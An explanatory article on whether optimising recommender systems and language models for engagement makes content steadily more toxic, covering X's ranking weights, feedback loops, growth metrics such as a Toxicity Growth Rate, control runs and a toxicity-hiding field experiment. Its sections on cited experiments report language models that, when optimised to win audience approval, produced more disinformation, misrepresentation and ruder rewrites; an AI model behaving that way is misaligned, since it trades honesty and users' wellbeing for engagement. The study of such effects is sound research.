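# Does repeatedly optimising for engagement make recommender systems more toxic, and how can the growth be measured?

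## What is optimised, what is repeated, and what counts as harm

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, such as social network posts, videos, songs or products. Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, trace the modern kind to the early 1990s, when Xerox PARC built the email filter Tapestry and a system called GroupLens began using the ratings of like-minded readers to predict how a reader would rate a news item. Most large platforms now rely less on ratings than on engagement, meaning the clicks, watch time, likes, replies and shares they record.

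A common charge against recommender systems is that they make what people see steadily more toxic, because they maximise engagement, learn from the result and repeat the process. This is a claim about change over time, so it can't be established by finding a lot of toxic material in a feed on one day, or by finding that another way of ordering the feed would have shown less.

### How a feed gets its order

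A recommender system, in the textbook version described by Castells and Jannach, uses a function f(u, i) to assign a utility to each pair of user u and item i, then shows the user the items with the highest utility. Nearly everything contentious concerns the choice of f. Engineers cannot observe utility directly, so they use recorded behaviour as a noisy proxy. Castells and Jannach point out that people do not necessarily like what they buy. The same is true of the posts they reply to.

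The social network X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it publishes much of its code. As X (2026) describes its "For You" feed, the system first gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the viewer follows and some from everywhere else, and drops duplicates, old posts and blocked authors. A neural network called Phoenix then predicts, for each remaining post, the probability that this particular viewer will like it, reply to it, repost it, click on it, and also that the viewer will mute or block its author or report it. A scorer multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

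score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The posts with the highest scores go into the feed. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author read the code with the help of AI, reports that the system selects 35 posts from a few thousand candidates.

Ranking differs from moderation, which removes content altogether. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) covers only what a system selects after ineligible items have been removed. On X, a separate filter removes spam, violence and similar content after the selection. A feed can therefore contain less harmful content because either the ranker or the filter changed, and it is impossible to tell which from the feed alone.

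X released its weights in August 2026. According to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, it withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules. Social Media Today listed the main weights: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying a post's link, against −31 for a block, −59 for a mute and −234 for a report. JOPR explains that each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take that action. Social Media Today misread the weights as points per action, but filing a report does not subtract 234 from a post's score. Reports are rare, so their predicted probability is tiny and needs a large weight to affect the score.

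An example with invented probabilities shows how much a feed's ranking depends on one weight. Three posts are candidates for the top spot in one viewer's feed. Likes have a weight of 0.5 and reposts a weight of 1, as on X, and only the weight on replies changes.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(repost) | Score with reply weight 0.5 | Score with reply weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.115 | 0.16 |
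| Explainer on a new tax | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.095 | 0.14 |
| Post calling the viewer's party traitors | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.060 | 0.42 |

The hostile post ranks last when a reply counts the same as a like. It moves to first at a reply weight of about 1.3, well below X's published weight, where it leads by a wide margin. The viewer rarely likes such posts but replies to argue with them, and the formula doesn't account for why she replied.

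The formula does have a term for reports. If the model also predicts a 1 in 900 chance that this viewer will report the hostile post, the penalty is 234/900, or 0.26, and the post's score drops to that of the holiday photo. An engagement formula can therefore raise or lower the ranking of hostile material, depending on which reactions it counts and how heavily it weights them.

Platforms change these weights often. Social Media Today reported that Twitter's 2023 formula weighted a reply 13.5 times as heavily as a retweet, while CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, put the ratio at 27. Both may have been right when they wrote. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted that Twitter had already updated the file once since releasing it.

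### Three things that can repeat

A feed can get worse over time only if something carries over from one round to the next, so a single bad ranking isn't enough. A round is one full cycle of choosing or writing content, observing engagement and adjusting to it. The thing that carries over may be the ranker, the people who make the posts, or a piece of text that a language model keeps revising.

Engineers retrain the ranker on new logs, which record how people responded to posts that the previous version chose. This creates a feedback loop, meaning that the system's output changes the data it learns from next. In X's system, engagement can also affect the feed before any retraining, because Phoenix takes the viewer's past engagement as an input. For example, an argument that a user joins one night can influence their feed the next morning.

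This kind of loop doesn't necessarily increase anything, though. Suppose the model predicted that the viewer would reply to 8 hostile posts in 100, and she replied to 8. The new logs match the old estimate, so her feed stays the same. Hostility rises only if she changes, so that she now replies to 10 or 12, or if the logs produce a wrong estimate of her behaviour.

Some evidence comes from X, where Ziv Epstein of Stanford University and his colleagues collected the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes the study. Replies made up 6.8% of the interactions but seemed to have an outsized influence on what people saw, and people tended to reply to posts that clashed with their stated values. The researchers write of "runaway feedback loops", which is a strong phrase for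 an observational study covering two months. A post can also clash with a reader's values without being rude.

X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, conceded part of the point, writing on X that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait (posts that provoke anger to get a response). He said that a "15x boost" to it for friends' posts had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, though the size of the cut is his own figure. In the code that JOPR read, the boost adds 15 to the ordinary reply weight of 5 when two users follow each other, quadrupling it to 20. Bier may have meant the added 15. In the example above, a weight of 20 raises the friend's photo from 0.16 to 0.31, still below the hostile post's 0.42, whereas multiplying the weight by 15 would put the photo far ahead.

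Creators adapt too. In *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) argue that recommendations influence what creators make, and so what there is to recommend next, although designers usually treat the available content as fixed. For example, within about a week of the release of X's weights, Social Media Today was advising brands to aim for posts that people re-share, and noting that divisive comments still work but carry a risk. Even if X stopped updating its model, the feed would keep changing because the pool of posts would change.

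The third possibility involves no platform. *LCO* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model is asked to make a tweet more engaging over several iterations, with the earlier attempt carried over each time. The tweet can get ruder without any change in a ranker or a population of users. GPT-3.5, an older language model, rates the results instead of people, so "engagement" here means one model's estimate of what readers would respond to.

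These processes run at different speeds and could fail for different reasons. If a tweet gets ruder across ten rewrites, that is weak evidence about what happens when a video site retrains its ranker, and vice versa.

### What counts as toxicity

Toxicity here means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Researchers usually measure it with a classifier, a program that gives each text a toxicity score between 0 and 1, rather than having people judge each post. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026), a study of how one hostile AI agent affects the others in a conversation, uses the open-source classifier Detoxify and sets the threshold for overt toxicity at 0.5. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026), which examines AI-run accounts called Chirpers, uses the same threshold because earlier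 studies did.

So the 0.5 threshold is largely a convention, and it affects what counts as a rise. If the average score in a feed climbs from 0.1 to 0.3, the language may have become noticeably harsher even if no post is flagged.

The definition also covers how a comment is expressed, regardless of whether it is justified. If a tenant publicly writes to her landlord that he is a disgraceful liar and her children have been freezing since November, the post is rude even if every word is true. Rudeness is enough because the definition joins its three adjectives with "or", and the landlord may well leave the discussion. A rise in toxicity could therefore partly be a rise in justified complaints.

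Conversely, a classifier that uses only the words of a post may wrongly give a high toxicity score to a reclaimed slur. When a gay man greets his friends with a word that would be an insult from a stranger, nobody in the conversation feels disrespected or is about to leave, so the post isn't toxic by the definition.

A calm post falsely claiming that a vaccine contains a poison is not toxic, but it may do more damage than insults. It is disinformation if the person spreading it knows it is false, and misinformation if they believe it. Whether a post is disinformation therefore depends on the facts and on the person's intent, which can't be determined from its tone.

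Other harms differ from toxicity more fundamentally, because most of them aren't properties of a single text. Hostility to an out-group (a group the speaker doesn't belong to) does appear in individual posts, but those posts are often civil. Polarisation occurs across a population, when its camps move further apart in opinion or come to dislike each other more. Loss of diversity is a feature of a person's whole feed. Compulsive use is a pattern in someone's behaviour, and even harmless content such as cat videos can produce it. Dean and colleagues sort such problems by level, placing addiction with the individual user and radicalisation with society.

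These harms often occur together, which is one reason people confuse them. After the Southport stabbings of July 2024, false claims that the attacker was a Muslim immigrant or asylum seeker spread online, and Amnesty International (2025) describes hateful narratives travelling on X as mobs attacked mosques and refugee shelters across the United Kingdom. The episode involved both disinformation and hostility to an out-group, yet a toxicity score could miss the central false claim because it can be stated without a rude word. Researchers therefore can't conclude from flat toxicity that these other harms are flat, or from rising polarisation that people are being ruder.

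### The argument in four premises

The charge against engagement ranking comes apart into four claims, each of which could be false while the others are true.

1. Harmful content draws more engagement than other content.
2. Ranking by engagement therefore shows people more of it than another ranking would.
3. What people see changes the users, the creators or the model, so that the next round starts from a higher level of harm.
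4. Nothing stops the rise.

Premise 1 looks odd when the harm is toxicity, because it requires toxic language to hold people's attention, and toxic language is by definition the kind that drives people out of a discussion. Both can be true if some people argue while others leave, or if the same people argue at first and leave later. The premise also has to be about posts, and data about accounts can mislead. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* found that toxic Chirpers get more engagement overall than non-toxic ones, but that 80% of the toxic Chirpers get slightly more on their non-toxic posts. For most of these accounts, something other than toxicity seems to attract the attention.

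Even if premise 1 is true, harm can stay level, because the formula may ignore or penalise the kind of engagement that increases. Premise 2 can also be true without any growth in harm. For example, a ranking may show 6% toxic posts for years where a chronological feed would show 3%. This gap between two feeds at the same moment is called amplification. A feed with large but constant amplification may be bad without getting worse over time.

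The claim about growth therefore rests on premises 3 and 4, and a toy model from Dean and colleagues shows why they need to be stated separately. It tracks a viewer's attention span. At each step, half of the old attention remains, and the quality of the latest video is added to it. If a viewer starts at zero and every video has quality 1, attention rises to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and approaches 2 without passing it. Each round starts higher than the last, as premise 3 requires, but the increases shrink towards zero. On a real platform, the limits on growth might include negative weights on mutes and reports, moderators' filters, or users closing the app when they have had enough.

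All four rest on the assumption that an observed rise is a rise in harm and not a classifier error. An error that stays the same from round to round has fairly little effect on the measured rise, since it shifts the first measurement along with the last. An error that changes as the content does is more dangerous. If posters take up new slang that the classifier wrongly treats as abuse, the scores rise even though people are no ruder than before. The scores can also stay flat during a real increase if posters learn to misspell their insults.

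## How to measure growth over rounds

A trajectory is the sequence of harm measurements for one user, topic or model over successive rounds. According to premises 3 and 4, toxicity trajectories will keep rising. There are many ways to measure this rise, and they can give opposite results for the same scores. Classifier errors are a separate problem, so we assume for now that every score is correct.

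Take three invented posts. Someone rewrites each of them four times, which gives five versions and five toxicity scores:

- Post A: 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06
- Post B: 0.10, 0.40, 0.35, 0.38, 0.36
- Post C: 0.50, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13

Post A gets a little ruder with every version. Post B gets much ruder once and then stays at about the same level. Post C starts out ruder than the other two ever get, loses most of its toxicity in the first rewrite and then slowly gets ruder again.

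Some measures also use data on viewers. Suppose 6,000 people see the first version of each post and 1,000 see each later version. The share of viewers who engage starts at 5% for every post and rises to 6% for A, 15% for B and 7% for C. In the formulas, s₁ and sₙ are the first and last toxicity scores, and e₁ and eₙ are the first and last engagement percentages.

| Measure | Formula | A | B | C |
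|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute change | sₙ − s₁ | +0.04 | +0.26 | −0.37 |
| Ratio to baseline | sₙ / s₁ | 3.0 | 3.6 | 0.26 |
| Slope per round | least-squares line through s₁ … sₙ | +0.010 | +0.050 | −0.072 |
| Theil–Sen slope | median of (sⱼ − sᵢ) / (j − i) over all pairs of rounds i < j | +0.010 | +0.018 | +0.010 |
| Exponential growth rate | least-squares slope of ln s | +0.27 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
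| Kendall's rank correlation | (rising pairs − falling pairs) / all pairs | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Share of items above 0.3 | versions above 0.3 / all versions | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Share of views above 0.3 | views of those versions / all views | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| Harm per unit of engagement | (sₙ − s₁) / (eₙ − e₁) | 0.040 | 0.026 | −0.185 |

Each post is worst on at least one row. B has the largest absolute change, A has the highest rank correlation and exponential rate, and C exposed the most people to a rude version. Five rows show C falling and two show it rising.

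### First round against last

The absolute change and the ratio use only two scores, so they are easy to understand but don't show what happened in between. They differ in how much the starting point matters. Post A's toxicity score tripled, but its most toxic version still scores lower than the least toxic version of post B.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write posts about news articles in ways that simulated readers would prefer, and had a larger model check the posts for disinformation. With one training method, the share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, a reported increase of 188.6%. When they used the same method on election messages, populist rhetoric rose from 26.69% to 29.87%, an increase of 11.9%. The two increases are almost identical in percentage points, at 3.13 and 3.18.

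When the baseline is small, a difference of one or two posts can also change the ratio a lot. El and Zou tested on 1,024 articles. If each article produced one post, disinformation rose from about 17 posts to about 49, an increase of about 188%. One more disinformation post in the baseline would have cut that increase to 172%, and one fewer would have raised it to 206%.

Averaging percentage changes can mislead further when the baselines differ. Disinformation rose in Qwen's posts under both training methods and fell in Llama's under both, from a much higher baseline of 7.78%. El and Zou average the four percentage changes and get +71.1%. Averaging the shares themselves gives a rise from 4.72% to 5.23%, a relative increase of 11%. Both calculations are correct, but the 71% figure is so high mostly because Qwen produced little disinformation to begin with.

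These numbers also come from one measurement before training and one after. They could support a claim that optimising for an audience increases disinformation, but they don't show whether the increase happened in a single jump or built up over rounds.

### Steady growth and one-off jumps

The least-squares slope is the slope of the straight line that best fits the scores from every round. It describes post A perfectly, at 0.01 per round. For post B it is 0.05 per round, which describes the post poorly because its score changed by +0.30, −0.05, +0.03 and −0.02 over the four steps.

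An exponential growth rate assumes that toxicity multiplies by the same factor each round. Researchers can estimate the rate by fitting a line to the logarithms of the scores, so it is undefined if any score is zero. A's rate of 0.27 corresponds to growth of about 31% per round, slightly more than B's 29%, even though B has the larger ratio. The assumption matters most for extrapolation. A's score would reach the maximum of 1 in about 10 more rounds if it kept growing by 31% per round, but would take 94 if it kept rising by 0.01. Five scores between 0.02 and 0.06 are too few to rule out either forecast with any confidence, though exponential growth must eventually stop because no score can exceed 1.

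Kendall's rank correlation uses only the order of the scores. It compares every pair of rounds and counts how often the later score is higher and how often it is lower. Post A's five rounds give ten pairs, and the later score is higher in all ten, so its coefficient is 1.0. It would also be 1.0 if the scores were 0.020, 0.021, 0.022, 0.023 and 0.024, or if they rose every round from 0.1 to 0.9.

The coefficient ignores the size of each change, which makes it misleading for post C. C's first version is more toxic than each of the four later ones, which gives four falling pairs. Toxicity then rises by 0.01 at each step among those four, which gives six rising pairs. The coefficient is (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2, the same as B's, although C's toxicity fell by three quarters and B's more than tripled.

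One common remedy is to report the Theil–Sen slope next to the rank correlation. This slope is the median of the slopes between all pairs of rounds, so a single strange value barely affects it. *New technological trajectories and research directions in Cloud Computing Technology, 2004-2021* (2022) uses both kinds of measure, with a test based on Kendall's coefficient to find which research topics are trending and the Theil–Sen slope to find how fast. The remedy fails for post C, whose slope is +0.01, the same as A's, because the one value that barely affects the slope is the starting point.

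Looking at the first step separately helps distinguish a one-off shift in toxicity from continued growth, a distinction central to the charge against recommender systems. Dropping round 1 changes B's coefficient from 0.2 to −0.33 and C's from 0.2 to 1.0. B's jump followed by a plateau is what one would expect if optimisation raised toxicity once and then did nothing more. Repeated rewriting does seem to be making C slowly ruder after a large initial improvement.

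### Posts, views and engagement

The mean toxicity score across many posts can hide growth in the most toxic ones. Suppose that over several rounds, 95 of 100 posts fall from 0.10 to 0.08, while the other 5 rise from 0.20 to 0.60. The mean barely changes, from 0.105 to 0.106, but the number of posts above 0.5 goes from none to five. If the harm comes mostly from a few vicious posts, the mean is close to useless.

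Counting the share of items above a threshold detects these five posts but misses any change that doesn't cross the threshold. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it misses B's entire rise. At 0.3, the pooled share for the three posts is one in three in every round, even though B gets much ruder and C gets much milder, because C is the only post above the threshold in round 1 and B is the only one from round 2 onwards.

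Prevalence, the share of content that is harmful, also depends on whether one counts items or views:

prevalence by items = harmful items / all items

prevalence by views = views of harmful items / all views

Suppose 5 of a platform's 100 posts are harmful in every round. If a ranker gives them 5% of all views in one round and 20% in the next, prevalence by items stays at 5%, but prevalence by views rises from 5% to 20%. The criticism of engagement ranking is mainly about prevalence by views, since a ranker can increase it even if nobody writes more harmful posts. Experiments in which a language model rewrites posts usually have no real views to count, so they can only measure prevalence by items.

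The last row of the table divides the harm gained by the engagement gained, which helps compare methods that optimise for engagement to different degrees. In El and Zou's social media experiment, engagement is the number of percentage points by which the trained model's win rate exceeds 50% when simulated readers choose between its posts and the untrained model's. One training method gave Qwen 5.44 points of engagement and 2.31 points of extra disinformation, and the other gave it 7.51 and 3.13. Both methods added about 0.42 points of disinformation per point of engagement, so the second seems to have gone further along the same trade-off, although two data points can't establish much.

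This ratio is unreliable when engagement barely changes. On a task where the models wrote sales pitches, one method raised Qwen's win rate by just 0.08 points and its rate of misrepresentation by 0.52 points, which gives 6.5 points of harm per point of success. Under the other method, Llama's win rate rose by 5.93 points and its rate of misrepresentation by 0.32 points, which gives a ratio of 0.05. The first ratio is 120 times the second because its denominator is almost zero. The sign can also mislead, because the ratio is positive whether toxicity and engagement both rise or both fall. A study that reports this ratio should also report the two changes used to calculate it.

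### The Toxicity Growth Rate

*LCO* introduces the Toxicity Growth Rate (TGR), a measure designed specifically for growth over rounds. In its tweet-rewriting experiment, Google's Perspective classifier scores each version. The calculation then has three steps.

First, for each trajectory of n scores, the researchers calculate Kendall's coefficient, which they write as κ:

κ = (C − D) / (½ n(n − 1))

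where C is the number of pairs of rounds in which the later score is higher and D the number in which it is lower. Second, they discard undefined scores, and then any trajectory that has fewer than two valid scores or in which the score never changes. Third, they calculate the share of the N remaining trajectories with a positive coefficient:

TGR = (number of trajectories with κ > 0) / N

A TGR of 76% means that in 76% of the trajectories, toxicity rose between more pairs of rounds than it fell. Despite the name, it doesn't mean that toxicity grew by 76%.

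A TGR of 0% would mean that no trajectory tended upwards, not that there was no trend. If scores vary at random, about half the trajectories will have a positive coefficient by chance, so a TGR of around 50% indicates no trend. The exact figure depends on the number of rounds, because a coefficient of exactly zero doesn't count as growth. Five different scores can come in 120 orders, of which 49 give a positive κ, 49 a negative κ and 22 a κ of zero. The expected TGR for a five-round study with no trend is therefore 41%. With ten scores there are 45 pairs, which can't split evenly unless there are ties, so the expected TGR is 50%.

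The measure also gives every rising trajectory the same weight. All three of the invented posts have a positive coefficient, so their TGR is 100%, even though their mean toxicity falls from 0.207 in the first round to 0.183 in the last.

The discard rules can raise or lower TGR. Suppose that out of 100 tweets, the model settles on a final wording immediately for 60, so their scores never change, while 30 get ruder and 10 get milder. The 60 are discarded, so TGR is 30/40, or 75%, though only 30% of the tweets got ruder. Under the rule on valid scores, a trajectory with two valid scores counts as a perfect trend based on a single comparison, because its coefficient can only be 1 or −1.

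To check whether a trend is more than chance, *LCO* applies a one-sample t-test to the coefficients. The null hypothesis is that the average κ is zero, and the test statistic is

t = mean of κ / (standard deviation of κ / √N)

For the three invented posts, the mean is 0.47, the standard deviation is 0.46 and t is 1.75. With so few trajectories, the one-sided p-value is 0.11, so the test would not support a claim of growth even though the TGR is 100%.

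The t-test uses the size of each coefficient, whereas TGR uses only its sign, so the two can disagree in larger samples as well. In one *LCO* comparison, GPT-3.5 had a higher TGR with a safety method than without it (58.76% against 54.54%) but a lower t (1.21 against 2.63). Neither number measures how much toxicity changed, because κ depends only on order. A t-test on κ can therefore give overwhelming evidence that toxicity rises even when each step is tiny.

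The value of t also grows with the number of trajectories, which *LCO* does not report next to its results, but some of the counts can be inferred. For GPT-4 without a safety method, the published TGR of 76%, t of 5.15 and p-value fit a one-sided test on 50 trajectories, 38 of them rising. For Llama-3.1-405B, the published figures fit 17 rising trajectories out of 20. Dividing t by √N gives an average coefficient of about 0.73 standard deviations for GPT-4 and 0.89 for Llama, so Llama has the larger effect despite its smaller t. With only 20 trajectories, though, Llama's true share of rising trajectories could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 97%.

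In a one-sided test for a rise, a p-value of 0.99 indicates a fall. *LCO* treats values close to 1 as a sign that any trend is insignificant, so its results favour the safety method more than the paper claims.

### Rounds that depend on one another

Many statistical tests for a trend assume that the observations are independent, but rounds rarely are. When a model rewrites its previous tweet, a rude version tends to lead to another rude version, and when a platform retrains its ranker on last week's clicks, this week's feed resembles last week's. When each score depends on the last like this, scores often drift upwards for a while by chance, which can look like a trend.

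Romano and Tirlea (2024), in *Permutation Testing for Monotone Trend*, measured how often the Mann–Kendall test, the standard trend test based on Kendall's coefficient, finds a trend where there is none. They simulated series in which each value equals 0.6 times the previous value plus random noise, so there is no long-run trend, and set the test to give a false alarm 5% of the time. It gave one 18.3% of the time with ten observations and 20.6% of the time with 1,000, so collecting more data didn't help. If each value instead tends to swing away from the last one, the test has the opposite problem and almost never detects a trend.

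This happens because neighbouring scores carry some of the same information, so κ varies more from one series to the next than the test assumes. Romano and Tirlea divide the statistic by an estimate of its spread that accounts for this dependence, and compare the result with values from random reorderings of the data. In the ten-observation case, this reduced the false alarm rate to 3.5%. However, the correction is guaranteed to work only for long series, and in some of their simulations with 50 observations the corrected test still gave false alarms at least 19% of the time.

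Smoothing the data can create the same problem. Suppose a researcher plots, each day, the average toxicity of the past seven days. Neighbouring points share six days of data, so they will be similar even if the days themselves are unrelated. *Practical Guide of Using Kendall's τ* (2020), a paper on detecting early signs of sudden change in a system, makes this point about statistics computed over a moving window. It recommends a modified Mann–Kendall test for short series.

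*LCO*'s t-test mostly avoids this problem because each trajectory contributes a single coefficient. Dependence between rounds makes the coefficients more spread out, but the standard deviation in the formula accounts for that, and the dependence doesn't push their average above zero if the scores have no tendency to move. Dependence between trajectories is a bigger problem. If a study starts five trajectories from each of 20 tweets, it has 100 trajectories but only 20 independent starting points, and some topics may lead to ruder rewrites than others. A simple solution is to average the coefficients for each starting tweet and run the test on the 20 averages.

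The measured trend also depends on how long the study lasts. Romano and Tirlea construct a series that almost always rises from one step to the next but falls in the long run because of rare, large drops. Something similar could happen on a platform if average toxicity rose by 0.001 in a normal week, but in one week in 100, at random, moderators carried out a purge that cut it by 0.2. Toxicity would fall over the years, but there would be a 90% chance that it rose in every week of a ten-week study.

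### Why a control run is necessary

Even a large, well-tested rise in toxicity might have nothing to do with optimising for engagement. Text passed repeatedly through a language model tends to take on patterns typical of the model's output, whatever the instruction was. Isolating the effect of the engagement objective requires a control that runs the same process for the same number of rounds without that objective.

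In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) effectively ran such a control, though for a different purpose. They gave a human-written text to a language model, passed its output to a fresh copy of the model, and repeated this 50 times. They told the model to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it, and never asked for engagement. They used six models and 20 starting texts, with five chains for each combination of text, model and instruction. Toxicity scores quickly clustered tightly near zero.

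They describe this as an attractor, a value towards which texts move wherever they begin. To locate it, they fit a line that predicts the final score from the initial one:

final score = I + s × initial score

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads to the value I/(1 − s). The closer s is to zero, the stronger the attractor, because the starting text makes less difference.

An example with invented numbers shows how an attractor can distort a measure of growth. If I is 0.018 and s is 0.1, the attractor is 0.02. A text that starts at 0.50 falls to 0.068, while one that starts at 0.005 rises to 0.0185, nearly quadrupling its toxicity without any engagement objective. TGR could therefore be close to 100% if a researcher chooses very mild starting tweets, because most trajectories will rise, and close to zero if she chooses hostile ones. A benchmark of 50% is right for scores that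 fluctuate around a fixed level, but the benchmark for rewriting has to come from a control run.

The quantity of interest is the difference between the two runs:

excess growth = change with the engagement objective − change without it

Excess growth, the change in the engagement run minus the change in the control, can reveal harm that no measure of a single run would detect. Suppose that the toxicity of tweets stays at 0.10 for ten rounds when a model optimises them for engagement, but falls to 0.01 when it merely rewrites them. The engagement run shows no growth, but excess growth is +0.09 because the objective has kept toxicity from falling. This is a realistic possibility, given that toxicity fell to near zero in the chains that Perez and colleagues ran. A single run can also overstate the harm. If toxicity rises by 0.04 in the engagement run and by 0.03 in the control, excess growth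 is only +0.01.

*LCO* has no control of this kind. It compares an unprotected model with models that use various safety methods, but the task in every condition is to make the tweet more engaging. The comparison can show that a safety method reduces the rise in toxicity, but not how much of that rise came from the engagement objective rather than from rewriting itself.

A good control keeps everything else the same, including the starting texts, the model, its settings and the number of rounds. If each round of the engagement run picks the most engaging of several candidate tweets, each round of the control should pick one at random. Every round should be recorded, because the first can be a poor guide to the rest. In one comparison by Perez and colleagues, Mistral-7B's text was less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's was much less toxic.

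On a live platform, an experimenter can give a random group of users a ranking that doesn't optimise engagement, then compare the posts they see with those other users see over the same months. This comparison removes the effect of elections, wars and anything else that makes everybody angrier at once. A serious limitation is that both groups read posts by the same creators. If creators become ruder because the engagement ranking rewards them for it, the control group sees ruder posts too, and the difference between the groups understates the growth. To capture how creators adapt, the experimenter would have to assign whole communities to each ranking, using communities that seldom read one another's posts.

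### What a study should report

No single measure separates a steady climb from a jump, or a large change from a trivial one. A study of growth over rounds should report at least these figures:

- the number of rounds, trajectories and independent starting points, and how many trajectories the researchers discarded and why;
- the mean score and a high percentile in every round, so that readers can see the shape of the change and what happens to the worst posts;
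- the absolute change from first round to last, with a confidence interval and the baseline, and a ratio only if the baseline is next to it;
- the change in the first step, separately from the slope over the remaining rounds;
- the share of harmful items in every round at a stated threshold, and the share of views if anybody viewed them;
- the change in engagement over the same rounds;
- all of these figures for a control run, and the difference in growth between the two runs, with a confidence interval;
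- if the study uses TGR, the number of rising, falling and level trajectories, the average κ and the TGR of the control run.

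## Whether toxic content draws more engagement

In a 2018 note, Facebook's founder Mark Zuckerberg observed that engagement with a post rises on average as the post nears the limit of what a platform allows, even when users say afterwards that they dislike it (cited in Grüning and Katsaros, 2026, *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*). His observation is close to premise 1 and comes from someone with access to the data, but it describes a correlation. Posts near the limit may draw more engagement because they are about subjects like elections or wars, which people would argue about however politely they were raised.

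The note also concerns average engagement, meaning how much engagement a harmful post gets compared with other posts. Marginal engagement is the change in a user's total engagement when such a post is added or removed. Suppose a user spends 20 seconds on each of 93 ordinary posts and a minute on each of 7 toxic ones, for a visit of 38 minutes. If the platform replaces the toxic posts with ordinary ones and she still reads 100 posts, the visit shrinks to about 33 minutes. If she instead reads until her train arrives, the visit still lasts 38 minutes, so the toxic posts added nothing. A ranker that predicts engagement post by post will rank the toxic posts higher in both cases, but the platform earns more from them only in the first.

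### Hiding toxic posts for six weeks

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) measured the marginal effect in a field experiment. In July 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements aimed at American desktop users, to install a browser extension whose description didn't mention toxicity. The extension only recorded activity for the first two weeks. For the next six, it also hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for 391 randomly chosen users, while the other 351 served as a control group.

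The extension scored text with Detoxify, or with substitutes for some other languages, and hid everything above 0.3, typically in about 0.4 seconds. At that score, roughly three in ten human raters would call a text toxic. (Jiménez-Durán's later summary in ProMarket gives the threshold as 0.2, but the working paper consistently uses 0.3.) When the extension hid a post in a feed, the next one moved up to fill the gap. The platforms' algorithms didn't react. They kept offering both groups content with an average score of about 0.06, which the extension reduced to 0.017 for treated users.

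The table gives each change as a percentage of that outcome's average. Brackets mark changes that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of content hidden | 4.9% | 7.2% | 6.3% |
| Active time | −9.2% | (−1.5%) | −6.8% |
| Number of visits | (−12%) | −24% | −22% |
| Posts and comments offered | −23% | (+0.1%) | (−5%) |
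| Advertisements offered | −27% | (−6%) | not measured |
| Comment sections opened | −24% | −13% | not measured |
| Likes, other reactions and posts | (−10%) | (+4%) | (+36%) |
| Toxicity of users' own posts | −30% | −25% | (−46%) |

"Offered" includes the posts the extension hid, so hiding them can't by itself lower the count. The fall on Facebook means people stopped scrolling sooner. They spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day there, out of about 14, and loaded 2.3 fewer advertisements.

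Most of the evidence that toxic content draws extra engagement comes from Facebook. On Twitter, people visited less often when toxic content was hidden, but they didn't spend significantly less time there. On YouTube, time spent fell by 6.8% when 6.3% of the comment text was hidden. Comment sections, unlike feeds, come to an end, so hiding comments leaves less to read, and a fall of about this size would be expected even if toxic comments were no more engaging than the rest. An index combining nine kinds of engagement across the three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations, and the narrower, preregistered index fell by 0.032. The larger fall is significant only at the 10% level when the errors are calculated more cautiously, to allow for similarity between the same person's days.

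These numbers may also not measure the effect of toxicity alone. Rankers put the posts they expect to be most engaging near the top, so replacing any of them with a lower-ranked post could reduce engagement. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues answer that an earlier experiment cut the amount of like-minded content on Facebook without changing how long people stayed. That supports their interpretation, but a control group that lost an equal number of random posts would have been more convincing.

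Treated users spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other social sites, such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. The three estimates for the treated platforms add up to a loss of about 2.3 minutes a day, so most of the lost time seems to have gone to competitors. A platform that hides toxic content alone may therefore lose more time than it would if all platforms did so. A switch to phones doesn't explain the drop, at least on Twitter, where treated users also posted less from the mobile app.

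### Clicks, replies and curiosity

Treated users opened fewer comment sections, but likes and posts didn't clearly fall on any platform. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that likes are public and can look like endorsements, while clicks are private. If so, a formula that rewards clicks or time would favour toxic posts, and one that rewards mainly likes might not. They don't report replies separately, even though X weights replies heavily.

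To see why people click, the researchers ran a survey experiment with 4,120 American adults. Participants practised copying out two posts, the second of which came in one of four versions. In one version, the author said they hated Black people, and its control changed a single word so that the author hated Mondays. In another, the author used an expletive to call the reader a moron, and in its control the author called the reader very misguided. Under each post was a link to three comments. Opening the comments took time and earned no money, but 34% of participants opened them.

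The toxic versions raised that share by 6.1 percentage points, or 18% of the average. Participants remembered the wording equally well in every condition, so the researchers attribute the extra clicks to curiosity rather than closer attention.

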